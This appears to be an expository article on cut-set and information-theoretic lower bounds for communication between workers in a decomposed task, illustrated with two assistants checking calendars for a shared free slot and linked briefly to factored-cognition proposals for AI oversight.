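# Cut-Set Information Bounds on Task Decomposition and Communication Complexity

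## What is a cut in a decomposed task, and what crosses it?

Communication complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how much people or computers must communicate to solve a problem when each holds only part of the data. *Communication and information complexity* (Braverman, 2022) traces the field's basic model to a 1979 paper by Andrew Yao. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the late 1940s, supplies a measure of how much a receiver can learn from a message, and engineers have long used that measure to find bottlenecks in networks. Together, the two fields show that when workers each hold part of an input, the number of bits that pass between any two groups of them limits what the groups can jointly compute, however able the workers are.

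### Workers, channels and cuts

A decomposition graph has a node for each worker, whether a person or an AI system, and an edge for each channel along which two workers exchange messages. For example, suppose workers A and B share one office, C and D share another, and each pair can exchange 100 bits a minute. A bit is one binary digit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Between the offices, B and C can exchange 8 bits a minute, and A and D only 2. A and C have no channel between them, and neither do B and D.

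A cut divides the workers into two groups, and its cut-set is the set of edges that run from one group to the other. Four workers allow seven cuts. One cut separates the offices, with A and B on one side and C and D on the other, and its cut-set is the two poor lines. Its cut capacity, the most bits that can cross in one time step (here a minute), is 8 + 2 = 10. The cut that isolates A has a capacity of 102. The cut that separates A and C from B and D has all four lines in its cut-set, for a capacity of 210.

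Crossing bits are all the bits sent across a cut, in both directions, over the whole run. If the two offices work for an hour, at most 600 bits cross between them, and perhaps far fewer. Bits sent over the fast lines inside each office don't count toward this total.

Papers define this graph in slightly different ways. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Distributed Function Computation* (Xu and Raginsky, 2015) gives every edge a direction and allows noisy channels. Its cut-set for a group of nodes contains only the edges leading into that group, so it counts traffic in one direction, whereas crossing bits count traffic in both. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2025) models teams of language-model agents with a separate node for each agent at each time step, so an agent's own reasoning is a chain of edges from its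 earlier states to its later ones.

### Two calendars

In the running example, two assistants each hold one person's calendar, with 1,000 slots marked free or busy, and they must say whether any slot is free for both people. This is set disjointness, the problem of deciding whether two sets (here, each person's free slots) have no element in common. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, calls it the canonical hard problem of the field. *Practical Quantum Appointment Scheduling* (Touchette, Lovitz and Lütkenhaus, 2018) studies a version in which the assistants must also name a common date if there is one.

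Suppose A has one calendar and C has the other. A can always send its whole calendar across the cut, and C can then work out the answer. This takes 1,000 bits, and so at least 100 minutes even with both poor lines at full capacity. Could the assistants find the answer with far fewer bits?

On most calendars, two people can find a shared free slot by exchanging only a few bits. If each slot is equally likely to be free or busy, one slot in four suits both people, and checking slots in order finds a shared one after about four tries. But communication complexity is the fewest bits that suffice on the worst input, and the hard calendars here are those that overlap in a single slot or not at all. The section on particular questions covers how many bits must cross the cut for these calendars.

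How much must cross a cut depends on where the data sits as well as where the channels run. If A held both calendars, A could settle the question alone and only the answer would need to cross. The same four workers and channels can therefore be a severe bottleneck for one division of the input and no obstacle for another.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

A message 1,000 bits long need not tell anyone 1,000 bits' worth of news. Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is before anyone reveals it. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

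H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

A slot that is free with probability 1/2 has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that is free with probability 1/10 has about 0.47 bits, because "busy" is usually the right guess. A calendar of 1,000 independent slots of the second kind has an entropy of about 469 bits. Shannon's source coding theorem shows that someone sending a great many such calendars can use about 469 bits per calendar on average, and that no code does better in the long run. Braverman notes that even for a single calendar, a good code's average length is within one bit of the entropy.

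Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the drop in uncertainty,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty left in X for someone who knows Y. Suppose every slot is a fair coin toss and a message lists the first 200. The receiver's uncertainty about the calendar falls from 1,000 bits to 800, so the mutual information is 200 bits. For a receiver who already knew 150 of those slots, the same message is worth only 50. This is conditional mutual information, which the notation I(X; Y | Z) expresses, with Z standing for what the receiver already knows. Sending the list twice makes the message 400 bits long and leaves it worth 200. A message can carry less information than its length in bits, but never more.

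### Protocols

A two-party protocol is a set of rules for a conversation between two parties, usually called Alice and Bob. The rules determine, from the messages so far, whose turn it is, when the conversation ends and what the answer is. Alice and Bob agree on the rules beforehand and cooperate fully. In Roughgarden's account, the only constraint is that each message can depend only on the sender's own input and the messages so far. A protocol's worst case is the length of its longest conversation on any input, and the communication complexity of a problem is the smallest worst case among the protocols that solve it. In the four-worker graph, everyone on one side of a cut plays Alice and everyone on the other side plays Bob.

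In this model, Alice and Bob may compute for as long as they like, and only the bits they exchange count. Its impossibility results therefore apply equally to a clerk and to a superhuman machine.

In one-way communication Alice sends a single message and Bob must then answer. Sometimes that is plenty. To find out whether the total number of free slots in the two calendars is even or odd, Alice need only send one bit, the parity of her own count. For other problems a reply changes everything, and Roughgarden gives a striking case, which is easiest to picture as a party of n guests. Alice and Bob both know which guests are acquainted with which. Alice holds a group of guests who all know one another, Bob holds a group in which nobody knows anybody else, and they want to find out whether one guest belongs to both groups. (Two guests cannot, since they would have to be both acquainted and strangers.)

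If Alice's group contains someone who knows fewer than half the guests, she names that person, which takes about log₂ n bits. If the person is also in Bob's group, they are done. If not, they both strike out everyone the named guest does not know, because the rest of Alice's group must be among that guest's acquaintances. If Alice has nobody to name, Bob names someone in his group who knows at least half the guests, if there is such a person. If that guest is not in Alice's group, they strike out all of the guest's acquaintances. Each of these steps removes about half of the party, and they start again with those who remain. When neither can name anyone, everyone in Alice's group knows at least half the guests and everyone in Bob's knows fewer than half, so the groups have nobody in common. The total number of bits grows like (log n)², which for 1,024 guests means a couple of hundred bits.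 Any one-way protocol needs a number of bits proportional to n.

This is set disjointness with extra structure in the sets, and the saving comes entirely from that structure. Ordinary calendars lack it, so the saving does not automatically carry over to them.

Parties can also communicate less by sharing random bits. Suppose the assistants want to know whether their two calendars are identical. Braverman shows that a protocol that must never err needs 1,001 bits, enough to send one calendar and a reply. If a small chance of error is acceptable, the assistants can agree beforehand on 20 random selections of slots. For each selection, Alice sends one bit saying whether the number of free slots in it is even or odd, and Bob compares it with his own. If the calendars differ anywhere, each selection exposes the difference with probability 1/2, so all 20 miss it about once in a million times. This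 takes 21 bits, including Bob's reply. The shared random bits don't count as communication because they contain nothing about either calendar. Alice and Bob can also toss their own coins instead of sharing random bits, and a theorem of Newman's, which Roughgarden proves, shows that this adds only order log n bits of communication.

### Why alignment researchers ask

Some proposals for safe AI build a capable system from many assistants, each of which sees only a little. *Factored Cognition*, a project description from Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on the idea, asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question and up to 100 fast copies of oneself to delegate to, each with 15 minutes and 100 helpers of its own. The hope is to solve hard problems out of "small and mostly context-free contributions". The attraction for safety is oversight, and Ought contrasts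 systems whose individual steps people can understand and supervise with systems supervised only on their final results. The scheme belongs to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's programme of iterated distillation and amplification, in which a machine learns to imitate such a team and then fills the assistants' roles in a larger one. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, distinguishes assistants who may read as much as their time allows from assistants who may look only at very small inputs (the later section on recursive schemes takes these up). In either case, the workers' contributions must combine into an answer that no single worker could reach, so it matters how much information passes between them.

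### The claim, and what it counts

The claim can now be put a little more carefully. Fix a cut. What the workers on one side learn about the inputs on the other side, measured in bits of mutual information, cannot exceed the number of crossing bits. If a problem has communication complexity K when its input is split in a certain way, then every team that splits the input that way across a cut, and solves the problem without error, must on some input send at least K bits over it. If at most c bits can cross per time step, the work takes at least K/c steps. Adding workers on either side, or cleverer ones, changes neither number. Xu and Raginsky state the network version as

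I(Z; Ẑ | W_S) ≤ T · C_S.

Here Z is the right answer, Ẑ is the estimate made by some worker in group S, W_S is everything the group held at the start, T is the number of steps, and C_S is the capacity of the channels leading into the group. The claim, proved in the next section, combines results from information theory and communication complexity and applies them to teams of assistants.

The cut-set bound concerns the total number of bits that cross the cut, which is different from how much one worker can read or one message can hold. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and *Beyond tokens* (2026) puts the most that one token can carry at the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 15 to 17 bits. A 500-token message therefore holds at most about 8,500 bits, but a team can exchange a thousand such messages. The same survey discusses agents that pass their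 internal vectors directly instead of writing text. This would greatly raise the limit on each message, but those bits would still count towards the total.

A worker's reading limit is even less closely related to the total number of bits that cross the cut. Saunders describes an assistant that is confined to tiny inputs but can pass material to other copies without reading it. If worker B forwarded A's entire calendar to C unread, 1,000 bits would cross the cut. A worker can also read far more than it sends, as when it reads a whole archive and reports one word.

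A task done by a single worker can also have a cut. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers a machine with a small memory that moves back and forth along a tape of n cells. A cut divides the tape between two parties, with Alice holding the cells on the left and Bob those on the right. Whoever holds the machine's current cell simulates the machine, and sends the contents of its memory to the other party each time the machine crosses the cut. With s bits of memory and r crossings, the parties send r × s bits in total. For one algorithm in the paper, this total stays close to n, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the size of the memory, so a machine with ten times the memory crosses the cut roughly a tenth as often.

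## Why do the bits crossing a cut limit what the whole can compute?

Suppose someone proposes a plan by which the two offices always settle the calendar question in 50 minutes. At 10 bits a minute, at most 500 bits can pass between them. Two people on a telephone could simulate the plan. One works out everything A and B would do, the other everything C and D would do, and they read out to each other only the messages that pass between the offices. This gives them a 500-bit protocol for the problem. If no such protocol exists, the plan must fail, regardless of what happens inside each office.

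This is the simulation argument, which *Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds* (Abboud, Censor-Hillel and colleagues, 2019) treats as standard in the theory of computer networks. It shows that the number of bits crossing the cut must be at least the communication complexity of the problem. Information theory gives another bound, based on the length and unpredictability of the answer. Both bounds hold for any team, but they are useful for different questions.

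### The simulation argument

Let f be a function of two inputs, x and y, and fix a cut. Suppose that:

1. At the start, x affects only what the workers on one side hold, and y only what the workers on the other side hold.
2. The workers' instructions, and anything else that both sides know at the start, do not depend on x or y.
3. Every worker stays on the same side for the whole run.
4. The count of crossing bits includes everything that one side can learn from the other, including what it can learn from silence, from timing and from the choice of recipient.

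Then any team that always computes f correctly and leaves both sides knowing the answer must, on some input, send at least as many bits across the cut as the communication complexity of f.

To prove it, we give x to Alice and y to Bob, and each simulates the workers on their own side. Alice knows what each of her workers holds and what rules each one follows, so she can work out their opening messages. She can simulate messages between her own workers without sending Bob anything. She sends Bob the messages that cross the cut, in an agreed order, and he does the same for her. Each then knows everything that has reached their own workers, so they can simulate the next step, and they continue this way to the end. This gives a two-party protocol for f that uses as many bits on each input as the team sends across the cut. Any protocol for f must use at least as many bits in the worst case as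 the communication complexity of f, so the team must send at least that many across the cut in its worst case.

Dividing the communication complexity by the cut capacity gives a minimum number of steps. Abboud and colleagues apply this to networks of n machines that can each send about log n bits to each neighbour per round. In one case the machines must compute the diameter of their network, which is the largest distance, counted in links, between any two of them. The hard part is designing a network where each side of a very small cut holds a lot of input that the other side can't see. Their network has a cut of only about log n links, but its diameter depends on a set disjointness problem with about n bits on each side. Since only about (log n)² bits can cross the cut per round, the machines need at least on the order of n/(log n)² rounds.

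The bound changes in two cases. If only one side has to know the answer, the bound falls by the length of the answer, which is one bit for a yes-or-no question, because that side could always send the answer to the other. If the workers may toss coins and sometimes err, the simulation yields a protocol that does the same, so the bound uses the communication complexity of such protocols. This can be far smaller, as it was for the two assistants who used 21 bits instead of 1,001 to check whether their calendars were identical.

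### What each condition does

Without a genuine division of the input, Alice could not even begin. If C already had a copy of A's calendar, she would need to know part of Bob's input to play her side, or he part of hers, and the calendar question might need no crossing bits at all. (Copied inputs matter a good deal for recursive schemes, and the section on HCH returns to them.)

The condition on instructions is easier to break by accident. If a manager reads both calendars and then, while setting up the team, tells C to "start with Tuesday at ten", the manager has carried information across the cut before the counting of bits began. To fix this, we can treat the manager as another worker on one side of the cut and count whatever they read from the other side as crossing bits.

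A worker who walks from one office to the other carries their memory along, so that memory has to be counted too, as it was for the machine moving along a tape. Abboud and colleagues note that the boundary does move in some earlier proofs, where Alice and Bob both simulate some of the same machines and each simulates fewer machines as the rounds go by. The simple argument above does not cover those proofs, which need a more involved analysis.

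The condition about silence needs the most care, because ordinary ways of counting bits violate it. When workers share a clock, one can inform another by saying nothing. *Silence* (2018) describes this as "sending a message by not sending a message". In *Multivalued Consensus*, Mizrahi and Wattenhofer (2026) had to allow for it in their lower bounds on the communication needed to reach agreement when some parties are faulty. In their example, a group of n − 1 parties wants to tell one other party a pair of numbers, r and j. Party j sends a single bit in round r, and everyone else stays silent throughout. The recipient gets one bit but learns roughly log R + log n bits from who sent it and when, where R is the number of rounds.

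The offices can do the same. If the first office sends the second a single bit during an hour, it can choose any of 60 minutes, either of two lines and either value of the bit, which gives 240 different signals, or 7.9 bits. The saving has no limit if the offices can wait long enough, since A could convey a 1,000-slot calendar by sending one bit in the right minute out of 2^1000.

Mizrahi and Wattenhofer give two remedies. One is to label every message with its sender, recipient and round, and to count the labels. The other is to measure the entropy of the traffic instead of the number of bits sent. *Energy-Efficient Distributed Algorithms for Synchronous Networks* (2023) builds the labels into the simulation. Alice and Bob each simulate their own side without hearing from the other, and when messages cross, they include the round number. A long silence then adds only the few bits needed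 to name the round in which it ended.

The correction is modest for a steady channel. Suppose all the traffic runs from the first office to the second, and each minute the 8-bit line can carry a message of any length up to 8 bits, or none. It then has 511 possible signals per minute, which can convey about 9.0 bits. Under the same rule, the 2-bit line has seven, which can convey about 2.8 bits. Over an hour, the two lines together can convey about 708 bits rather than 600. If every message had to be full length, with an idle line sending a fixed pattern, the total would be exactly 600 bits.

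Silence helps little on some problems. *The hardness of Median in the synchronized bit communication model* (2011) concerns two parties who each hold a set of numbers and want the median of the two sets combined. Without a clock, order log n bits are enough. With a clock and a polynomial limit on running time, the parties still cannot reduce this to order (log n)^c bits for any fixed c below 1.

### The information version

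The simulation argument needs the communication complexity of f, which may be hard to find, and it concerns the worst input. The theorem of Xu and Raginsky needs neither. It treats the inputs as random, with a known distribution, and allows approximate answers and noisy channels:

T · C_S ≥ (1 − δ) log₂(1/E[L(W_S, ε)]) − h₂(δ).

As before, S is the group on the receiving side of the cut, W_S is what it holds at the start, T is the number of steps, and C_S is the capacity per step of the channels leading in. Z is again the right answer and Ẑ some worker's estimate of it. The other symbols are new:

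- ε is the largest error that still counts as close enough. It is zero if the answer must be exact.
- δ is the greatest chance the team may take of missing Z by more than ε. The theorem requires δ ≤ 1/2.
- L(W_S, ε) is the small ball probability. It is the chance that the best possible guess falls within ε of Z, for a guesser who knows W_S and has heard nothing from outside. E[L(W_S, ε)] is its average over the possible values of W_S.
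- h₂(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ)) is the entropy of an event with probability δ.

The "ball" is the set of answers within ε of the guess. If Z is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and an error of 0.01 is acceptable, the ball around the best guess has length 0.02, so L is 0.02 and log₂(1/L) is 5.6 bits. Halving the acceptable error adds one bit.

The proof puts the conditional mutual information I(Z; Ẑ | W_S) between two limits. The upper limit comes from the channels. Take noiseless ones to begin with, and let M be everything that arrives in S from outside during the run. Whatever the workers in S tell one another, they work it out from W_S and M, so Ẑ depends on nothing else that bears on Z. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, is that no computation on a message can increase what the message reveals. Hence

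I(Z; Ẑ | W_S) ≤ I(Z; M | W_S) ≤ H(M) ≤ T · C_S.

The last inequality holds because M can take at most 2^(T·C_S) different values. (With silence counted as a possible signal, C_S is 11.8 for the offices with variable messages, not 10.)

For noisy channels, Xu and Raginsky add up the information one step at a time. Given what S already holds and has received, the new information that arrives in one step cannot exceed the sum of the channels' Shannon capacities. A channel's Shannon capacity is the most mutual information that a single use can create between its input and output. For example, a channel that flips one bit in ten at random has a capacity of 0.53 bits per use. This part of the proof requires that the channels be independent of one another and that the noise in one step not depend on earlier steps. The workers in S may send replies throughout, which can help the others decide what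 to send but do not raise the limit.

The lower limit comes from the quality of the answer. Compare the real estimate with a blind one, which has the same distribution for each value of W_S but no other connection with Z. The real estimate is close enough with some probability p, which is at least 1 − δ. The blind estimate is close enough with some probability q, which is at most E[L(W_S, ε)], because no guess from W_S alone can beat the best guess. Now I(Z; Ẑ | W_S) is exactly the relative entropy between the two situations, a measure of how easily observations tell them apart. Someone who observes only whether the estimate was close enough cannot tell them apart more easily than someone who observes everything. So

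I(Z; Ẑ | W_S) ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≥ p log₂(1/q) − h₂(p).

The second inequality drops the term (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − q)), which is never negative. Since p ≥ 1 − δ ≥ 1/2, replacing p with 1 − δ and q with E[L(W_S, ε)] cannot increase the right-hand side. This gives the right-hand side of the theorem, and the channel limit gives the left.

Xu and Raginsky credit the framework to two earlier papers. Ayaso, Shah and Dahleh (2010), in *Information Theoretic Bounds for Distributed Computation Over Networks of Point-to-Point Channels*, bounded the time a network needs to estimate numerical quantities to a given mean-square error. They also explained that conditioning the mutual information on W_S amounts to letting everyone in S see everything that S holds, so that only what crosses the cut counts. Their bound uses differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous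 quantities. When all the workers want the same number, the joint differential entropy of those identical quantities is minus infinity, so the 2010 paper adds artificial random quantities for the workers to learn. Xu and Raginsky avoid this problem by looking at one worker's estimate, and their proof covers answers of any kind.

Como and Dahleh (2009), in *Lower bounds on the estimation error in problems of distributed computation*, improved on the early results of Ayaso and colleagues for noisy channels. They showed that the average error shrinks strictly more slowly than one would predict from the cut's capacity, because the channels occasionally go through stretches of unusually bad noise.

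### A 100-bit answer

Suppose C must report, for each of 100 slots, whether exactly one of the two people is free. Every slot in A's calendar is a fair coin toss. C's own calendar is then no help at all, and all 2^100 answers are equally likely given everything on the receiving side. C must get the whole list right, with a chance of error of at most 0.1. Here L is 2^−100 and h₂(0.1) is 0.47, so the bound is

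0.9 × 100 − 0.47 ≈ 89.5 bits.

If the cut can carry 27 bits per step, three steps bring only 81 bits, so the team needs at least four.

The figure of 89.5 bits is the information in an estimate that is right nine times in ten and otherwise a random wrong answer. A team could produce such an estimate by sending all 100 bits on most occasions and nothing useful on the rest, so the figure does not show that a limit of 90 bits is enough. If the lines are noiseless and can never carry more than k bits in total, counting gives a stronger bound. C can receive at most 2^k different messages, each leads to one answer, and each answer is correct with probability 2^−100, so C is right with probability at most 2^(k−100). For k = 90 that is less than one in a thousand. To be right nine times in ten, C needs the full 100 bits, which still takes four steps at 27 bits a step.

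A small change in the question shows the effect of averaging over W_S. Let C report which of the 100 slots are free for both people, and let C's calendar be random too. Wherever C's calendar is busy, C already knows the answer. About half the slots remain open, so the entropy of the answer given C's calendar is 50 bits. But the average of L is (3/4)^100, and log₂ of its inverse is only 41.5, because the average gives extra weight to the lucky cases in which C's calendar is nearly full. With an error of 0.1, the theorem requires 36.9 bits, which is a correct bound but a looser one than for the other question.

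### Why a yes-or-no answer defeats this version

If C needs to know only whether some slot suits both people, there are two possible answers. Guessing the more likely one is right at least half the time, whatever C's calendar contains. So L is at least 1/2, log₂(1/E[L(W_S, ε)]) is at most 1, and the theorem never requires more than one bit, however many slots there are.

In an example from Xu and Raginsky, two workers each hold one random bit and want to know whether their bits differ. With an error probability of 0.1, the theorem requires 0.43 bits of information. If the line between them flips 30% of the bits sent, its capacity is about 0.12 bits per use, so they need at least four steps. Noise can increase the number of steps, but not the amount of information that has to arrive.

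The weakness comes from the proof's step from the messages M to the estimate Ẑ. M may reveal hundreds of bits about A's calendar, and C may need all of them to find the answer. But Ẑ is a single yes or no, so it can hold at most one bit about Z, and the proof counts only that bit. To show that a decision problem requires a lot of communication, one has to either measure how much the conversation must reveal about the inputs or find the problem's communication complexity and apply the simulation argument.

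## How many bits does a given question force across a cut?

Whether the offices can always settle the calendar question in 50 minutes, with at most 500 bits crossing between them, depends on the communication complexity of set disjointness. Two sides can settle any question if one sends its whole input and the other replies with the answer. For a yes-or-no question about two inputs of n bits each, this takes n + 1 bits, or 1,001 for the calendars. The counts below assume that both sides must learn the answer. The hard part is proving that no other exchange can use far fewer bits.

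### Counting transcripts

The correct answers form a table with a row for every calendar Alice might hold and a column for every calendar Bob might hold. We assume for now that there is no randomness, so each pair of calendars leads to one fixed transcript, the full record of the bits Alice and Bob exchange. If the pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′) lead to the same transcript, so does the mixed pair (x, y′). Alice, who holds x, follows the first conversation as long as Bob's bits match it, and Bob, who holds y′, follows the second as long as Alice's bits match it. The two conversations are identical, so neither Alice nor Bob deviates from the transcript.

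The cells with a given transcript therefore form a rectangle, meaning every combination of some set of rows with some set of columns. The transcript determines the answer, so if the protocol never errs, all cells in each rectangle have the same correct answer.

A fooling set is a collection of cells with the same answer, chosen so that mixing any two of them produces a cell with the other answer. No two of its cells can share a transcript. For example, if a calendar has two slots, Monday and Tuesday, Alice and Bob can't meet when Alice is free only on Monday and Bob only on Tuesday, or vice versa. If both cases led to the same transcript, so would the case where both are free only on Monday, and they would miss the meeting.

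For n slots, Chattopadhyay and Pitassi (2010), in *The Story of Set Disjointness*, take all the pairs of calendars in which Bob is free exactly when Alice is busy. There are 2^n such pairs, one for each calendar Alice might hold, and none has a shared free slot. If we mix two of these pairs, (x, y) and (x′, y′), a shared free slot appears. Since x and x′ differ, some slot is busy in one and free in the other, say busy in x and free in x′. That slot is also free in y, which is the opposite of x, so x′ and y share it. The 2^n pairs thus need 2^n different transcripts, and the pairs that do share a free slot need at least one more. A protocol of b bits has at most 2^b transcripts, so b must be at least n + 1.

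Without randomness, no protocol for set disjointness uses fewer bits in the worst case than sending the whole calendar. The offices need 1,001 bits, so the 50-minute plan must fail on some pair of calendars.

The rank method uses linear algebra to get the same kind of result. The table becomes a matrix, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A rectangle of ones is a matrix of rank 1, so the number of "yes" rectangles is at least the rank of the whole matrix. The matrix for disjointness has the full rank of 2^n, which gives a lower bound of n bits. The matrix for equality, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, also has full rank and gives the same bound.

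### What shared coins can and cannot do

Without randomness, then, finding out whether two calendars are identical takes as many bits as finding out whether they overlap. With shared random bits, checking whether they are identical takes fewer bits than checking for overlap, and the assistants needed only 21 to compare their calendars by parities. In general, Sağlam and Tardos note in *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (2013) that a message of log₂(1/ε) bits brings the chance of error down to ε. The length of the message doesn't depend on the length of the calendars, so 20 bits and a reply would work equally well for a million slots.

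A single slot in which the calendars differ makes the parities disagree in half of the comparisons. A shared free slot has no such effect, because Alice's free Tuesday contributes the same amount to her parity whether or not Bob is free that day. This doesn't rule out a better method, and researchers took several years to do so. In 1986 Babai, Frankl and Simon proved that randomised protocols for disjointness need at least order √n bits. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger later raised this bound to order n, which is the best possible, and Razborov then simplified the proof.

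These proofs use Yao's principle. A protocol with shared coins is a random choice among deterministic protocols. If it errs with probability at most ε on every input, then its average error over any distribution of inputs is also at most ε, so at least one of the deterministic protocols has average error at most ε on that distribution. It is therefore enough to find one distribution of calendars on which every short deterministic protocol errs with probability more than ε.

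For 999 slots, Razborov's distribution divides the slots at random into a group of 499 for Alice, a group of 499 for Bob, and one leftover slot. Alice's 250 free slots are chosen at random from a pool of 500, made up of her group and the leftover slot. Bob's 250 are chosen the same way from his group and the same leftover slot. Only the leftover slot can be free for both, which happens with probability 1/4. Neither Alice nor Bob knows which slot it is.

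In Chattopadhyay and Pitassi's account, the core of the proof is an inequality that holds for every rectangle R:

P(R and overlap) ≥ α · P(R and no overlap) − 2^(−δn),

where α and δ are positive constants. Informally, a transcript that leaves many calendars open for both people cannot rule out the leftover slot. Now add up the inequality over all the rectangles in which the protocol answers "no shared slot", of which there are at most 2^b. If the protocol is nearly always right, these rectangles contain almost all of the non-overlapping cases, which have probability 3/4. It then wrongly answers "no" with probability at least about (3/4)α − 2^(b−δn). To make that small, b has to be close to δn or larger.

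In this version α is less than one per cent, so the argument directly covers only protocols with very small errors. It still establishes the growth rate for every error below 1/2, because the parties can repeat a protocol a fixed number of times and take the majority answer. The argument doesn't give a useful number of bits for 1,000 slots.

### Measuring what the conversation reveals

In 2004 Bar-Yossef, Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar published a different proof, which measures what the parties learn. The information cost of a protocol is

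IC = I(X; Π | Y) + I(Y; Π | X),

where X and Y are the two inputs and Π is the transcript. The first term is what Bob learns about Alice's calendar, and the second is what Alice learns about his. Information cost is never more than the length of the conversation, because each bit tells its sender nothing and its receiver at most one bit.

A yes-or-no answer limits the bound to one bit in Xu and Raginsky's theorem, but not here, because the whole transcript counts.

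Disjointness consists of n small questions, one per slot, about whether both people are free. Each answer is the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. Suppose Alice and Bob have a protocol for disjointness and want the AND of two bits. They put these bits in slot i and fill the other slots with invented entries that never make both people free in the same slot. The calendars can then overlap only in slot i, so the protocol's answer is the AND they want.

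In Braverman's version, Alice invents both entries for each slot before the real slot i, Bob invents both for each slot after it, and each tells the other only the entry that the other needs. These messages contain nothing about the real bits, so they add no information cost. Braverman shows that the information costs of the n versions of this game, one for each position of the real slot, add up to the information cost of the original protocol. A protocol for disjointness must therefore reveal at least n times as much as the protocol for one AND that reveals the least.

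It remains to show that one AND costs something. This isn't obvious, because the two bits in this game are never both 1, so the answer is always 0. But the protocol must also be right if both bits do turn out to be 1. The probability of a transcript t is a factor that depends on Alice's bit times a factor that depends on Bob's, and so

P(t | 0,0) · P(t | 1,1) = P(t | 0,1) · P(t | 1,0).

If the conversation revealed nothing, each transcript would have the same probability on inputs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). By this equation, it would also have that probability on (1,1), so the parties would wrongly answer 0 there. A correct protocol must therefore reveal at least a fixed amount c of information about each slot, and disjointness needs at least cn bits.

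The gap between information cost and communication can be much larger than this. Braverman describes a function, constructed by Ganor, Kol and Raz, whose communication complexity is exponentially larger than its information cost. But when a team must answer many independent copies of the same question and may make small errors, the communication per copy approaches the information cost.

### The constant for disjointness

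How large is c? Braverman, Garg and colleagues (2012), in *From Information to Exact Communication*, worked out the information cost of AND exactly, and with it the leading term for disjointness, which is about 0.4827n bits. Filmus, Hatami and colleagues (2017), in *Information complexity of the AND function in the two-party, and multiparty settings*, repaired some gaps in the proof and left the number unchanged. It holds under particular conditions:

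- The protocol may use coins, and its chance of error must be small on every input.
- The number of slots goes to infinity first, and only then does the permitted error go to zero.
- The constant is the largest information cost of AND over all distributions in which the two bits are never both 1, for protocols that are nevertheless right on all four inputs.

Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016) proved in *Trading information complexity for error* that allowing a fixed small error ε lowers the constant multiplying n by an amount of order h₂(ε). The number of bits required still grows linearly with n.

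For 1,000 slots the leading term is 483 bits, about 48 minutes of traffic, plus a smaller term that the theorem doesn't specify. So the 50-minute plan is impossible without randomness. If the offices can toss coins and accept a tiny chance of error, the theorem doesn't determine whether the plan can work, because 500 bits is too close to the leading term.

Two people can settle a single slot while revealing less than half a bit, using a protocol with a clock that runs from 0 to 1. Anyone who is busy picks a random moment and buzzes when the clock reaches it, while anyone who is free stays quiet. The first buzz ends the conversation with the answer "no", and if the clock runs out, both people are free. When Alice buzzes, Bob learns that she is busy, but she learns only that he hadn't buzzed yet. Ordinary protocols can imitate the clock by dividing it into r ticks, but they then reveal more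 than the ideal amount by something of order 1/r². No protocol with a fixed number of rounds reaches the ideal, so a team that wants to approach 0.4827n needs many rounds.

If the assistants want to list every shared slot, not just learn whether one exists, the leading term rises to about 1.4923n.

### What newer proofs add

Much of the later work aims for simpler arguments, or for better bounds on questions where the older arguments give weak ones. One such question is disjointness with a promise that the calendars share at most one slot. The fooling set above does not work there, since mixing two of its pairs can create many shared slots, which the promise rules out. Yang and Zhang (2023), in *Lifting Theorems Meet Information Complexity*, give a proof that uses neither entropy nor rank. They take a rectangle with no overlapping pairs and measure what fraction of the 3^n non-overlapping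 pairs it contains. They then delete the slots one at a time so that the rectangle stays free of overlaps and the fraction grows by a factor of at least 3/2 each time. No fraction can exceed 1, so the original one was at most (2/3)^n. A protocol without coins therefore needs at least (3/2)^n rectangles, which for 1,000 slots means at least 585 bits, even with the promise.

A second problem is finding a shared slot when there are many. Proofs based on entropy often lose a square root here, because a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε differs from a fair coin by about ε but has only about ε² less entropy. In *A Min-Entropy Approach to Multi-Party Communication Lower Bounds* (2025), Huang, Mao and colleagues replace entropy with min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely value and avoids this loss.

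Suppose two people each have about a million slots (2^20, to be exact) and are free in a random one in 32. They share about a thousand free slots and need to name one. If Alice lists her free slots one after another, Bob will be free in one after about 32 tries. Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constant and logarithmic factors, no protocol does better. The earlier bound said nothing useful about this case. (Their theorem also covers larger teams, which a later section takes up.)

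Wunderlich (2026), in *A note on exact external information complexity*, measures a slightly different quantity, the information that an eavesdropper who hears the whole conversation learns about both inputs. For a single AND, this is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, a value Braverman, Garg and colleagues had already published. Wunderlich's short proof makes the inputs (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) equally likely. No rectangle with a single correct answer contains two of them, so the transcript always identifies the input. Using the same three inputs in every slot shows that a protocol that must always list the shared slots correctly needs at least 1.585n bits.

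The exact value is unknown even for the next case up, where there are two slots and each person is free in at most one. The eavesdropper must learn between 2.121 and 2.131 bits.

### Busy people are cheaper

The hard calendars have many free slots, but not too many. If the two people's free slots add up to more than 1,000, they must share one, and the assistants can find this out by exchanging two ten-bit counts. If each person has at most k free slots, Alice can list hers in about k log₂(2n/k) bits. Sağlam and Tardos note that, by the rank method, protocols without coins can't improve on this by more than a constant factor. For ten free slots out of 1,000, the list takes 78 bits.

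With shared coins the logarithm disappears. Håstad and Wigderson found a protocol that needs only order k bits, however many slots there are:

1. The parties share a long list of random sets of slots. Alice finds the first set on the list that contains all of her free slots and sends its position. A random set contains k given slots with probability 2^(−k), so the position takes about k bits to write down.
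2. Bob discards any of his free slots that lie outside this set, since Alice is busy then. If the two people share no free slot, about half of his go.
3. They swap roles and repeat with what is left. The messages get shorter as the lists shrink.
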